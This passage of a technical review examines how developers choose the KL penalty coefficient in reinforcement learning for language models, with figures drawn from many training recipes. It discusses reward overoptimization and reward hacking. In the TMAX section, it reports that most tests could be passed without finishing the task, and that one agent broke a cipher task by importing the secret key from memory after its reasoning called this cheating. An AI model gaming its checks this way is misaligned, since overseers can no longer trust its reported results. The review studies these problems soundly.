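The effect of a coefficient also depends on how the code handles response length. If it averages the penalty over 500 tokens instead of summing it, but leaves the score unchanged, a coefficient of 0.05 is equivalent to 0.0001 on the summed penalty. If it divides the whole loss by the length, as the original version of GRPO does, the reward and the penalty shrink by the same factor. Length also changes how strict a target divergence is. A target of eight nats allows a third of a nat per token over Ziegler and colleagues' 24-token continuations, but only 0.008 nats per token over a 1,000-token answer.

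The effect of β also depends on where the penalty enters. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns against comparing the β of PPO with that of GRPO, because PPO puts the penalty in the reward, token by token, and GRPO makes it a separate term of the loss. As a result, when GRPO in its original form divides each score by the standard deviation of the scores for the same prompt, it doesn't rescale the penalty, and the effective coefficient varies between prompts. With β = 0.1, the effective coefficient is 0.02 on a prompt where that deviation is 0.2, and 0.2 on a prompt where the deviation is 2. Tang and Munos showed that the usual estimate of the divergence in GRPO's loss also leads to a different optimum.

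SuperHF's coefficient multiplies the forward KL, and the other term in the loss measures how well the model imitates the chosen response. The reward is used only to choose that response, so the coefficient's default value of 0.23 is not measured in points of reward per nat.

For these reasons, a sweep within one setup says more than any comparison between papers.

### A larger reward model and a smaller coefficient

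Ivison and colleagues come closest to testing what the reliability rationale predicts about β. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with PPO on about 61,000 prompts. They used two reward models, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons made by GPT-4. They tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05 and tested the resulting policies on 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

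Overall performance fell sharply as β decreased with the smaller reward model, but held up better with the larger one. The larger model's best result came at a lower β and exceeded every result from the smaller model. The paper used a β of 0.05 for the 13-billion-parameter reward models and 0.0325 for the 70-billion-parameter ones. Its interpretation matches the reliability rationale that larger reward models are harder to overoptimize against, so the policy can safely move further from the reference model.

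The result also counts against the idea that the size of the updates explains the coefficient. The best β changed when only the reward model changed, while the policy, prompts, learning rate and batch size stayed the same. Training used each batch of responses for a single update, so the samples always came from the current policy and clipping had almost no effect.

Differences in scale complicate this reading. Ivison and colleagues did not normalize the scores, and they note that reward models trained in different ways can have very different output ranges. If the larger model's scores spread 35% less than the smaller one's, β would have to fall from 0.05 to 0.0325 to restrain the policy equally, however reliable the models were. The difference could equally go the other way, because a more accurate reward model, if calibrated, is more confident and spreads its scores more widely. In that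 case, the policy gained even more freedom than the two coefficients suggest. Ivison and colleagues report that PPO was quite robust to differences in range, but a sweep with rescaled scores would settle whether scale explains the lower β.

It is also unclear which kind of quality matters. They also trained reward models on a broader mixture of comparisons and tested all four in two ways. RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. In the best-of-16 test, the reward model picks among 16 responses from the untrained policy, and the score is the average of the benchmark results.

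| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | β used | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 0.05 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 0.05 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 0.0325 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 0.0325 | 61.8 |

The coefficient varied with the reward model's size, not with its RewardBench score. The small model trained on the mixture had the highest RewardBench score of the four but still got the larger coefficient, and its policy did worse than the one trained with the less accurate model of the same size. So a developer can't derive β just from a reward model's accuracy. Accuracy on responses the policy didn't write may be a poor predictor of errors on the responses that optimization will find.

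The best coefficient also depended on the benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges which of two answers is better, the policies did best at the lowest β. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, performance dropped sharply at the lowest β. The reward models had been trained on GPT-4's preferences, so optimizing them hard still produced answers that GPT-4 preferred, even as it damaged the arithmetic. Under the reliability rationale, the same reward model was a good proxy for one true reward and a poor proxy for another, and each has its own best coefficient. Someone who judged the policies by AlpacaEval 2 alone would conclude that the penalty hardly matters.

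The same split appeared when Ivison and colleagues continued their best run for three passes over the prompts. AlpacaEval 2 kept improving throughout, but GSM8k peaked after one pass, and IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit formatting instructions, peaked after half a pass. Neither the reward nor the divergence indicates when these peaks occur, so developers choose when to stop, as they choose β, according to which results they think matter. This fits poorly with the Bayesian rationale, under which training should run to convergence.

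### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

Researchers who still train against learned reward models mostly choose β from a short list. *RLBFF* (2025), which trains reward models on yes-or-no judgments, tried only 0.01 and 0.05 for the policy, and 0.01 gave better results. Since 0.01 was the lower of the two, the best value could be lower. *RLBFF* also used a KL penalty when training a reward model that writes text before giving a judgment. For that model, it tried five values from 0.001 to 0.3 and again chose 0.01, but this time both lower and higher values gave worse results.

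*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* did not search extensively for the best coefficient because computing power was limited. It used 0.05 for its smaller Pythia models and 0.1 for a Qwen model. A later check on the smallest Pythia model found that 0.03 gave a higher gold reward than 0.05, but the main experiments were already finished. Many published coefficients were probably chosen in a similar way, so a value in a paper is weak evidence that the researchers considered it ideal.

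*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares three values of the KL coefficient β for a method that collects new comparisons in three rounds. The middle value, 0.03, gave the best final results on all three benchmarks, and a smaller β made the gains less stable. The researchers adjusted the exploration weight along with β to keep the incentive to explore comparably strong, so the differences probably come from β.

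The other sweep is in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. Larger coefficients kept the policy closer to the reference but also limited what it could discover. No setting reached as high a gold reward as the paper's own method, which suppresses individual updates where the reward model seems unreliable. The researchers argue that the penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction, because it penalizes every kind of deviation equally. They accept the aim of the reliability rationale but dispute that a KL penalty is a good way to achieve it. A developer who can tell where the reward model is unreliable has little need for a general penalty on distance from the reference.

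Changing β or the reference during a run is still unusual. Both changes helped in the summarization experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, but moving the reference helped more. They suggest that moving the reference keeps the policy in the region where the reward model was found to be accurate in the previous stage, while lowering β only weakens the pull toward the old reference. Longer stages worked better than short ones, which favours an explanation based on the reward model's reliability. If moving the reference only limited updates, frequent moves should work at least as well.

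### Why the coefficients are so far below 1

Except for values chosen to be extreme, every coefficient here is well below 1. On the Bayesian interpretation, using a coefficient of 0.02 is equivalent to counting each comparison fifty times, and using 0.001 is equivalent to counting it a thousand times.

A rough calculation shows why nobody sets β to 1. Suppose the scores of the reference policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The tilted distribution then has an average score σ²/β higher than the reference, at a divergence of σ²/(2β²). For a calibrated reward model, σ is probably close to 1, because a model with that spread would predict about 72% of labelers' choices between two responses, and InstructGPT's reward models predicted 70% to 72%. At β = 1, the policy would therefore move only half a nat from the reference, slightly more than it would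 by drawing three responses and keeping the best, and developers who use reinforcement learning want a bigger change.

The same formula suggests that the nominal coefficients exaggerate how much weight the comparisons receive. At β = 0.02, the optimum would be 1,250 nats away, with an average score 50 standard deviations above the reference. Real scores don't extend that far, and training stops long before the policy could get there. An alternative is to calculate the coefficient that would have put the optimum where a policy actually ended up. For one of Stiennon and colleagues' summarization policies, at 14 nats, that coefficient is about 0.19, which counts each comparison roughly five times. Even 100 nats, the upper end of the usual range in Bai and colleagues' runs, corresponds to counting each comparison 14 times rather than a thousand. These figures are only indicative, because they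 assume normal scores and a policy that gets as much reward as possible for its divergence. They suggest that when β is very small, the length of training determines how far the policy moves and the penalty has little effect.

A defender of the Bayesian rationale could accept counts of 5 or 14 by imagining a panel of labelers, but no developer in these papers chose β by deciding how large the panel should be. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, take the rationale more seriously than most and apply it to the reward instead. They define a good response as one that people would prefer to some chosen comparison response with score r₀. The likelihood is then the probability of being good, and its logarithm replaces the raw score:

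u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r₀)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The transformed reward grows almost in step with the raw score below r₀ and levels off above it. In the three-response example, take B, with a score of 1, as the comparison response. C's score of 3 then makes it 1.8 times as likely as B to be good, so at β = 1 the transformed reward multiplies C's odds against B by 1.8. The raw scores would multiply them by 7.4. The difference matters most at small coefficients. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 290 with the transformed reward and 485 million with the raw scores. If two responses both score above r₀, the transformed reward can't multiply the odds of one against the other by more than 2^(1/β), however much the reward model overrates one of them.

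Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful or harmless and judged the results with a larger reward model and a larger PaLM 2 model. At every divergence from the reference, policies trained on the transformed reward won more often than those trained on the raw score. They also relied less on shortcuts, such as formatting every answer as a list or telling the user to consult a professional.

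The Bayesian view led to a better reward, but not to a value for the coefficient. Wang and colleagues treated 1/β as an adjustable exponent on the probability that a response is good, and chose its values using a rule of thumb for the KL divergence each would produce. They also had to choose r₀, which for helpfulness they set at the 85th percentile of the supervised model's scores because that worked well.

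## What happened to the penalty when rewards could be checked

From early 2025, many developers trained language models to reason by rewarding only what a program could check, such as a final answer that matches the known solution or code that passes a set of tests. This change is a natural experiment on the KL penalty because it removes the learned reward model. The first rationale, that the penalty keeps the model's responses within the range where the reward model is reliable, mostly no longer applies. The other two still do, because each update still relies on a batch of sampled responses, and the starting model still has qualities that a correctness check doesn't measure.

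The penalty's effect is hard to isolate because developers changed other things at the same time. Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to tens of thousands, and some teams started from base models without supervised fine-tuning. Few teams published results for the same recipe with and without the penalty.

### Why developers dropped it

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, set β to zero because a rule that compares an answer with the solution does not become less accurate as the policy moves. This reason follows from the first rationale. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters in 27 hours on eight GPUs, and it solved 43.3% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a record for its size at the time. The result shows that a model can learn well without the penalty, but not that the penalty would have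 hurt, since every run in the paper had β = 0.

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, appeared in the same week and gave a different reason for dropping the penalty. It argues that a model learning long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting distribution, so the restriction "is not necessary". This argument is incomplete on its own because, under the first rationale, a policy that moves far is exactly the kind that needs restricting. It also requires the reward to stay accurate far from the start. *DAPO* addresses this separately by replacing the reward model, which a policy can exploit, with a check of the final answer.

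A correct policy may also not have to be far from the reference policy. Suppose the reference solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. A policy that always solves it, and keeps the reference's relative probabilities among correct answers, is log(1000), or 6.9 nats, from the reference. At β = 0.04, the penalty for that distance is 0.28 points. *DAPO* gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the policy that is always right would still score higher than the reference.

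Trained policies diverge much further than this, probably because they write much longer responses and every token can add to the divergence. *DAPO* allows up to 20,480 tokens. Over 10,000 tokens, an average drift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats. At β = 0.04, that gives a penalty of 4 points, twice the gap in reward between a right and a wrong answer. The penalty can therefore outweigh the reward even when a fully correct policy exists a few nats from the reference.

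The same coefficient matters less with short responses. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), from the same month, kept β = 0.04 but limited responses to 700 tokens. At that length, the same drift per token would produce a penalty of 0.28 points. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which trained a range of open base models, also kept the penalty in its objective, so practice was still divided.

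Mistral's reasons for dropping the penalty were more practical. *Magistral* (2025), the report on its first reasoning models, states that the policy diverges substantially with or without a penalty, and that keeping a copy of the reference model is not worth the computation. Mistral also tried the penalty to keep responses varied and found that it "primarily hinders training". These observations come from real runs, but the report gives no figures for them. The policy may also have moved far despite the penalty just because the coefficient was small.

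The reference copy needs more memory and computation as the model grows, a drawback unrelated to the three rationales. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. At 16-bit precision, a second copy would take about 1.5 terabytes of memory and would have to process every response. The paper says Zhipu dropped the penalty from the model's reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement", but again gives no comparison. Some rewards in that stage came from judge models, which can make mistakes, so Zhipu dropped the penalty even where the first rationale still partly applied. According to Lambert, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, has used neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy in its recipes from *Kimi K2* (2025) to *Kimi K3* (2026).

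Better-controlled evidence comes from Shah and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, where accuracy improved as the KL coefficient β fell from 1 to 0.05. All three rationales are compatible with this result, so it doesn't help choose between them. With an exact reward, the first two give no reason to use a fixed reference, and the third's Bayesian target becomes more accurate as β falls. If the reference policy is right half the time, that target is right 73% of the time at β = 1 and almost always at β = 0.05.

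*DAPO* removed the penalty but did not measure the effect of removing it. It did measure several other changes one at a time, which together raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's AIME score from 30 to 50. How quickly the field dropped the penalty is therefore better evidence of what developers believed about it than of what it does.

### When two copies of the model disagree

Developers kept a limit on updates but gradually redesigned it around a problem that a fixed reference can't address. The program that generates responses and the one that computes updates give slightly different token probabilities, so the policy that wrote the responses (the inference copy of the model) differs slightly from the one the algorithm improves (the training copy).

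GLM-5 is an example of the damage this can do. At each step, its attention mechanism selects the 2,048 earlier entries that seem most relevant. Some fast selection routines can return different entries for the same input, so the training copy could read different parts of the text from the inference copy. With these routines, performance fell drastically after only a few steps of reinforcement learning, and entropy dropped sharply. A slightly slower routine that always returns the same entries solved the problem.

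A penalty toward the reference would not have detected this fault. On the first batch, the policy and the reference have identical parameters, so the divergence between them is zero when the same program computes both, even though the training and inference copies already give different results.

GLM-5's remedy builds on a technique called IcePop. For each token, the algorithm computes

ρ = (probability under the training copy) / (probability under the inference copy)

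using the parameters that generated the response. If ρ lies between 1/2 and 2, the token's contribution to the update is multiplied by ρ. Otherwise the token contributes nothing. (*GLM-5* calls the bound of 2 β, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient.)

| Inference copy | Training copy | ρ | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.40 | 0 |
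| 0.001 | 0.003 | 3.00 | 0 |

Multiplying by ρ corrects for the fact that a slightly different policy chose the token. A mask sets extreme weights to zero, which discards some data so that a few unreliable tokens can't distort the update. The ordinary clipping rule still applies to the ratio between the updated policy's and the old policy's token probabilities. This stage trains on fresh samples, so that ratio stays close to 1 and the mask limits the update more than clipping does.

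The table also shows a weakness in the rule, which keeps a token whose probability differs by 40 percentage points between the copies but discards one that differs by 0.2. Qi and colleagues' DPPO avoids this by masking tokens according to the absolute difference in probability.

GLM-5 applies a similar limit when it trains agents that write code or search the web. These tasks take so long that the system updates the policy without waiting for every response to finish, and it may do so several times during one response. The algorithm compares the current policy directly with the probabilities recorded when the tokens were generated, which avoids storing old versions of the model. Lambert writes that Kimi's method also masks tokens, but selects those whose log-ratio falls outside an interval. He thinks drift from the sampling policy, rather than from the starting model, has become the main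 cause of failure in training agents.

Long tasks make this drift worse because small disagreements accumulate. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, with up to 65,536 tokens per attempt. If the two copies' log-probabilities differ by a random 0.01 at each token, the total difference over a full-length attempt is typically about 2.6, which means the copies disagree about its probability by a factor of about 13. In *TMAX*, instability increased after about ten turns and did not appear in pilot experiments with fewer than five.

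### A small penalty in an unstable run

*TMAX* is also the most informative of these recipes about the penalty. Runs often collapsed after 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but lowered the overall reward. Ivison and colleagues therefore left it out and relied instead on DPPO, higher numerical precision in the model's last layer, and 32 attempts at every task. Trained without the penalty, their 9-billion-parameter model improved from 41.9% to 57.2% on Terminal-Bench Lite.

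The second rationale predicts this for a penalty toward a fixed reference. The penalty pulls the policy back toward a working model, which helps when updates go wrong but also opposes useful changes, so a limit that moves with the policy is a better tool. However, the paper doesn't report the coefficient or the size of either effect, and a smaller coefficient might have offered a better compromise.

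The lower reward is also hard to interpret because the tests that produced it were weak. For a later version of the paper, the team had a language model examine all 14,601 training tasks. It judged that 76% had tests that an agent could pass without fully completing the task, and that another 11% gave the answer away. It found only 8% free of problems. Even if the model was too strict, the penalty may have removed some reward that the agent should not have received.

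In response, the team repaired the tests, discarded tasks it could not repair, and kept β at zero. Critics of the penalty recommend the same approach for learned reward models, but tests are easier to repair because a programmer can read a test and see what it misses, which nobody can do with a reward model. A light check of the trained model still found two clear cases of cheating. In one, the task was to break a cipher, and the model imported the secret key from the program's memory. Its reasoning described this as cheating before it submitted the result. Both attempts scored zero, so the tests worked in these two cases.

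*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) provides a cleaner case for the second rationale. In its controlled experiments, small models learned from scratch, with a reward only at the end of each attempt. Without a KL penalty, GRPO got worse as training went on. A penalty with β = 0.04, measured from the policy that had generated the batch, stabilized it and allowed several updates on the same data. Because there was no pretrained model, the penalty could not have helped by preserving a prior.

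### Where a fixed reference still helped

Some teams found that they could not remove the penalty. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training a model to reason about space in videos collapsed without a penalty, and that β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. A coefficient this small has almost no effect on which policy is best, since it subtracts only 0.01 points from the reward even at 100 nats from the reference. The penalty must therefore help by changing how training proceeds, which again favours the second rationale.

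One possible mechanism is the estimator k3, which GRPO normally puts in its loss. If the policy samples a token that it makes 100,000 times less likely than the reference model does, k3 is about 100,000. Even with a coefficient of 0.0001, the penalty then pushes the token's probability up with a weight of about 10, more than most rewards would. The penalty could therefore be negligible in a stable run and strong in an unstable one. But such large, rare corrections also add noise, so the mechanism would not help everywhere.

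*ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, kept the penalty through an unusually long run and periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. In theory, the penalty then mostly slows the policy down, since the pull toward the original model disappears over time. *ProRL* started from a model that could already write long chains of reasoning, which may be why staying near that model hurt its results less than it would have hurt *DAPO*'s. But this can't fully explain the difference between recipes, because Ivison and colleagues also started from models with extensive earlier training and got more reward without a penalty.

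*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. This fits the first rationale if answers in mathematics are easier to check than those in other domains. However, domains also differ in response length and in how often the starting model succeeds. Both change how much a given β restrains the policy, so the best β could vary even if every check were exact.

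The most direct support for the first rationale comes from *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate apps and websites using a reward that is only partly verifiable. The reward check compares the agent's next action with the one in a recorded demonstration, although a different action might have worked just as well. An agent can therefore score higher by learning the habits of whoever made the recordings, without completing more tasks. With a small KL penalty, scores on recorded tasks remained a useful guide to success in live use.

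This is the same problem that Gao and colleagues measured with their gold model, although no learned reward model was involved here. It is therefore more useful to classify rewards by their accuracy than by whether a neural network or a program computes them. An answer key for competition problems with integer answers is close to exact. A test suite for a complicated programming task, or a single recorded action, may be no more reliable than a good reward model.

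### Replacing what the reference had supplied

A correctness check doesn't assess how a model reaches its answer. Under the third rationale, the prior matters here because the posterior keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities among equally correct responses. Developers who dropped the penalty ran into problems with how their models reached answers, and solved them one at a time.

One problem was loss of variety. In *DAPO*'s early runs, entropy fell quickly and the responses to some prompts became nearly identical. PPO-style clipping usually sets an upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. This restricts rare tokens more than common ones, because a token at 0.01 gets no further upward push in a batch once it reaches 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8. If a token rose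 exactly to the limit in every batch, it would need about 22 batches to go from 1% to 50% with a limit of 1.2, and 16 with a limit of 1.28. The change kept entropy higher and added 2 points to the AIME score.

Mistral adopted the same method after a plain entropy bonus proved unreliable. With the same coefficient, entropy fell when the model trained on mathematics alone and rose too much when it trained on mathematics and code. *Magistral* also reports trying a KL penalty measured from a moving average of the policy's recent parameters, but finding it simpler to adjust the clipping limit by hand.

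Neither method reproduces the effect of the prior. A higher clipping limit makes it easier for any rare token that leads to correct answers to become common, whether or not the reference policy would have used it in that context. This protects exploration, as these developers wanted, but not the original distribution.

A second problem was that models in Mistral's preliminary experiments often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in one response. The text was coherent and could lead to a correct answer, so the check did not discourage it. If the starting model rarely mixed languages, the Bayesian posterior would rarely do so either. Mistral instead translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and added 0.1 to the reward when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. This nearly eliminated the mixing.

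The example supports both sides of the dispute about the prior. Mistral had to notice the problem before it could write a reward to correct it, while a prior would have discouraged the problem even if no one had noticed it. But the specific reward then solved the problem without holding back the model's reasoning, as critics of the Bayesian view said a better reward would.

GLM-5's last reinforcement learning stage, which covers writing, conversation and other general tasks, still uses learned reward models. The first rationale should apply in full here, but the report describes different safeguards. The stage combines rules, reward models that output a score, and language models that write an evaluation, because each makes different mistakes. It also uses responses by human experts as examples of style, since training only on the model's own text tends to make it verbose and formulaic. These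 examples serve part of the purpose that staying close to a supervised model served in older recipes.

### Keeping earlier abilities

Developers have another reason to stay near the starting model, which none of the three rationales covers. A model trained hard on mathematics might lose other abilities. This could happen even if the reward were exact and every update reliable, because nobody tests those abilities during training.

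According to Lambert's summary, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that a model's divergence from its starting point, measured on the new task, predicts how much it forgets of earlier tasks. Divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at the same level of performance on the new task, because it trains on the model's own responses. Among the many policies that solve a task, it tends to find one close to the starting model.

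This is an argument for staying close to the reference model, but a weaker one for a penalty, because the policy tends to stay close without one. Lambert gives an example from the Allen Institute for AI, in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model trained for about a million episodes with no penalty (β = 0). Its reward climbed steadily, while its divergence from the reference rose at first and then fluctuated instead of growing without limit.

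The divergence in *RL's Razor* is also KL(π_ref‖π), the reverse of the usual penalty, and the difference matters for forgetting. If the starting model solves a type of problem by one particular method 20% of the time, and training reduces this to 0.1%, the usual divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), is only 0.22 nats, because the policy rarely does anything the reference would not. KL(π_ref‖π) is 0.88 nats, and it would become infinite if the method disappeared entirely. A model can therefore lose a fairly common behaviour while the usual penalty stays small. The k3 penalty customarily used in GRPO happens to follow the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), so it may protect earlier abilities better than its designers intended.

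A correlation across trained models also does not prove that adding a penalty would prevent forgetting. For example, OpenAI increased the penalty coefficient β a hundredfold for an InstructGPT model, but this did not reverse the model's drop in scores on public tests.

Mistral's results suggest that a model trained without a penalty need not forget much. Magistral Medium's reinforcement learning used only text problems in mathematics and code, yet its score on an internal test of calling software functions rose from 87.2 to 87.4, and its score for following instructions rose from 86.8 to 87.4. It also improved by 12 points on one test of reasoning about images. There was no matching run with a penalty, and benchmarks can miss losses in areas they don't cover.

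GLM-5 went through three successive stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agentic tasks and general use, and its developers warn that such a sequence can gradually erode skills from earlier stages. They deal with this in a final round of distillation, in which the model learns from its own earlier versions. Models saved at the end of earlier stages act as teachers, and each supplies prompts from its own training set. The current model writes a response, and each token receives the advantage

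A = log[π_teacher(token) / π(token)]

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the current model gives it 0.2, the advantage is +0.92, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the advantage is −0.92. Computing the advantage doesn't require comparing several responses to the same prompt, so the model writes only one response per prompt.

This advantage is the negative of the log-ratio in the standard KL penalty, with a teacher in place of the reference policy. Its average is −KL(π‖π_teacher), so the final stage amounts to training on the penalty without a reward. Compared with a penalty during reinforcement learning, this stage leaves the model free to change while it acquires a skill and uses teachers that already have the skills worth keeping. It also covers the prompts on which those skills matter, which a penalty on the current task's prompts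 does not.
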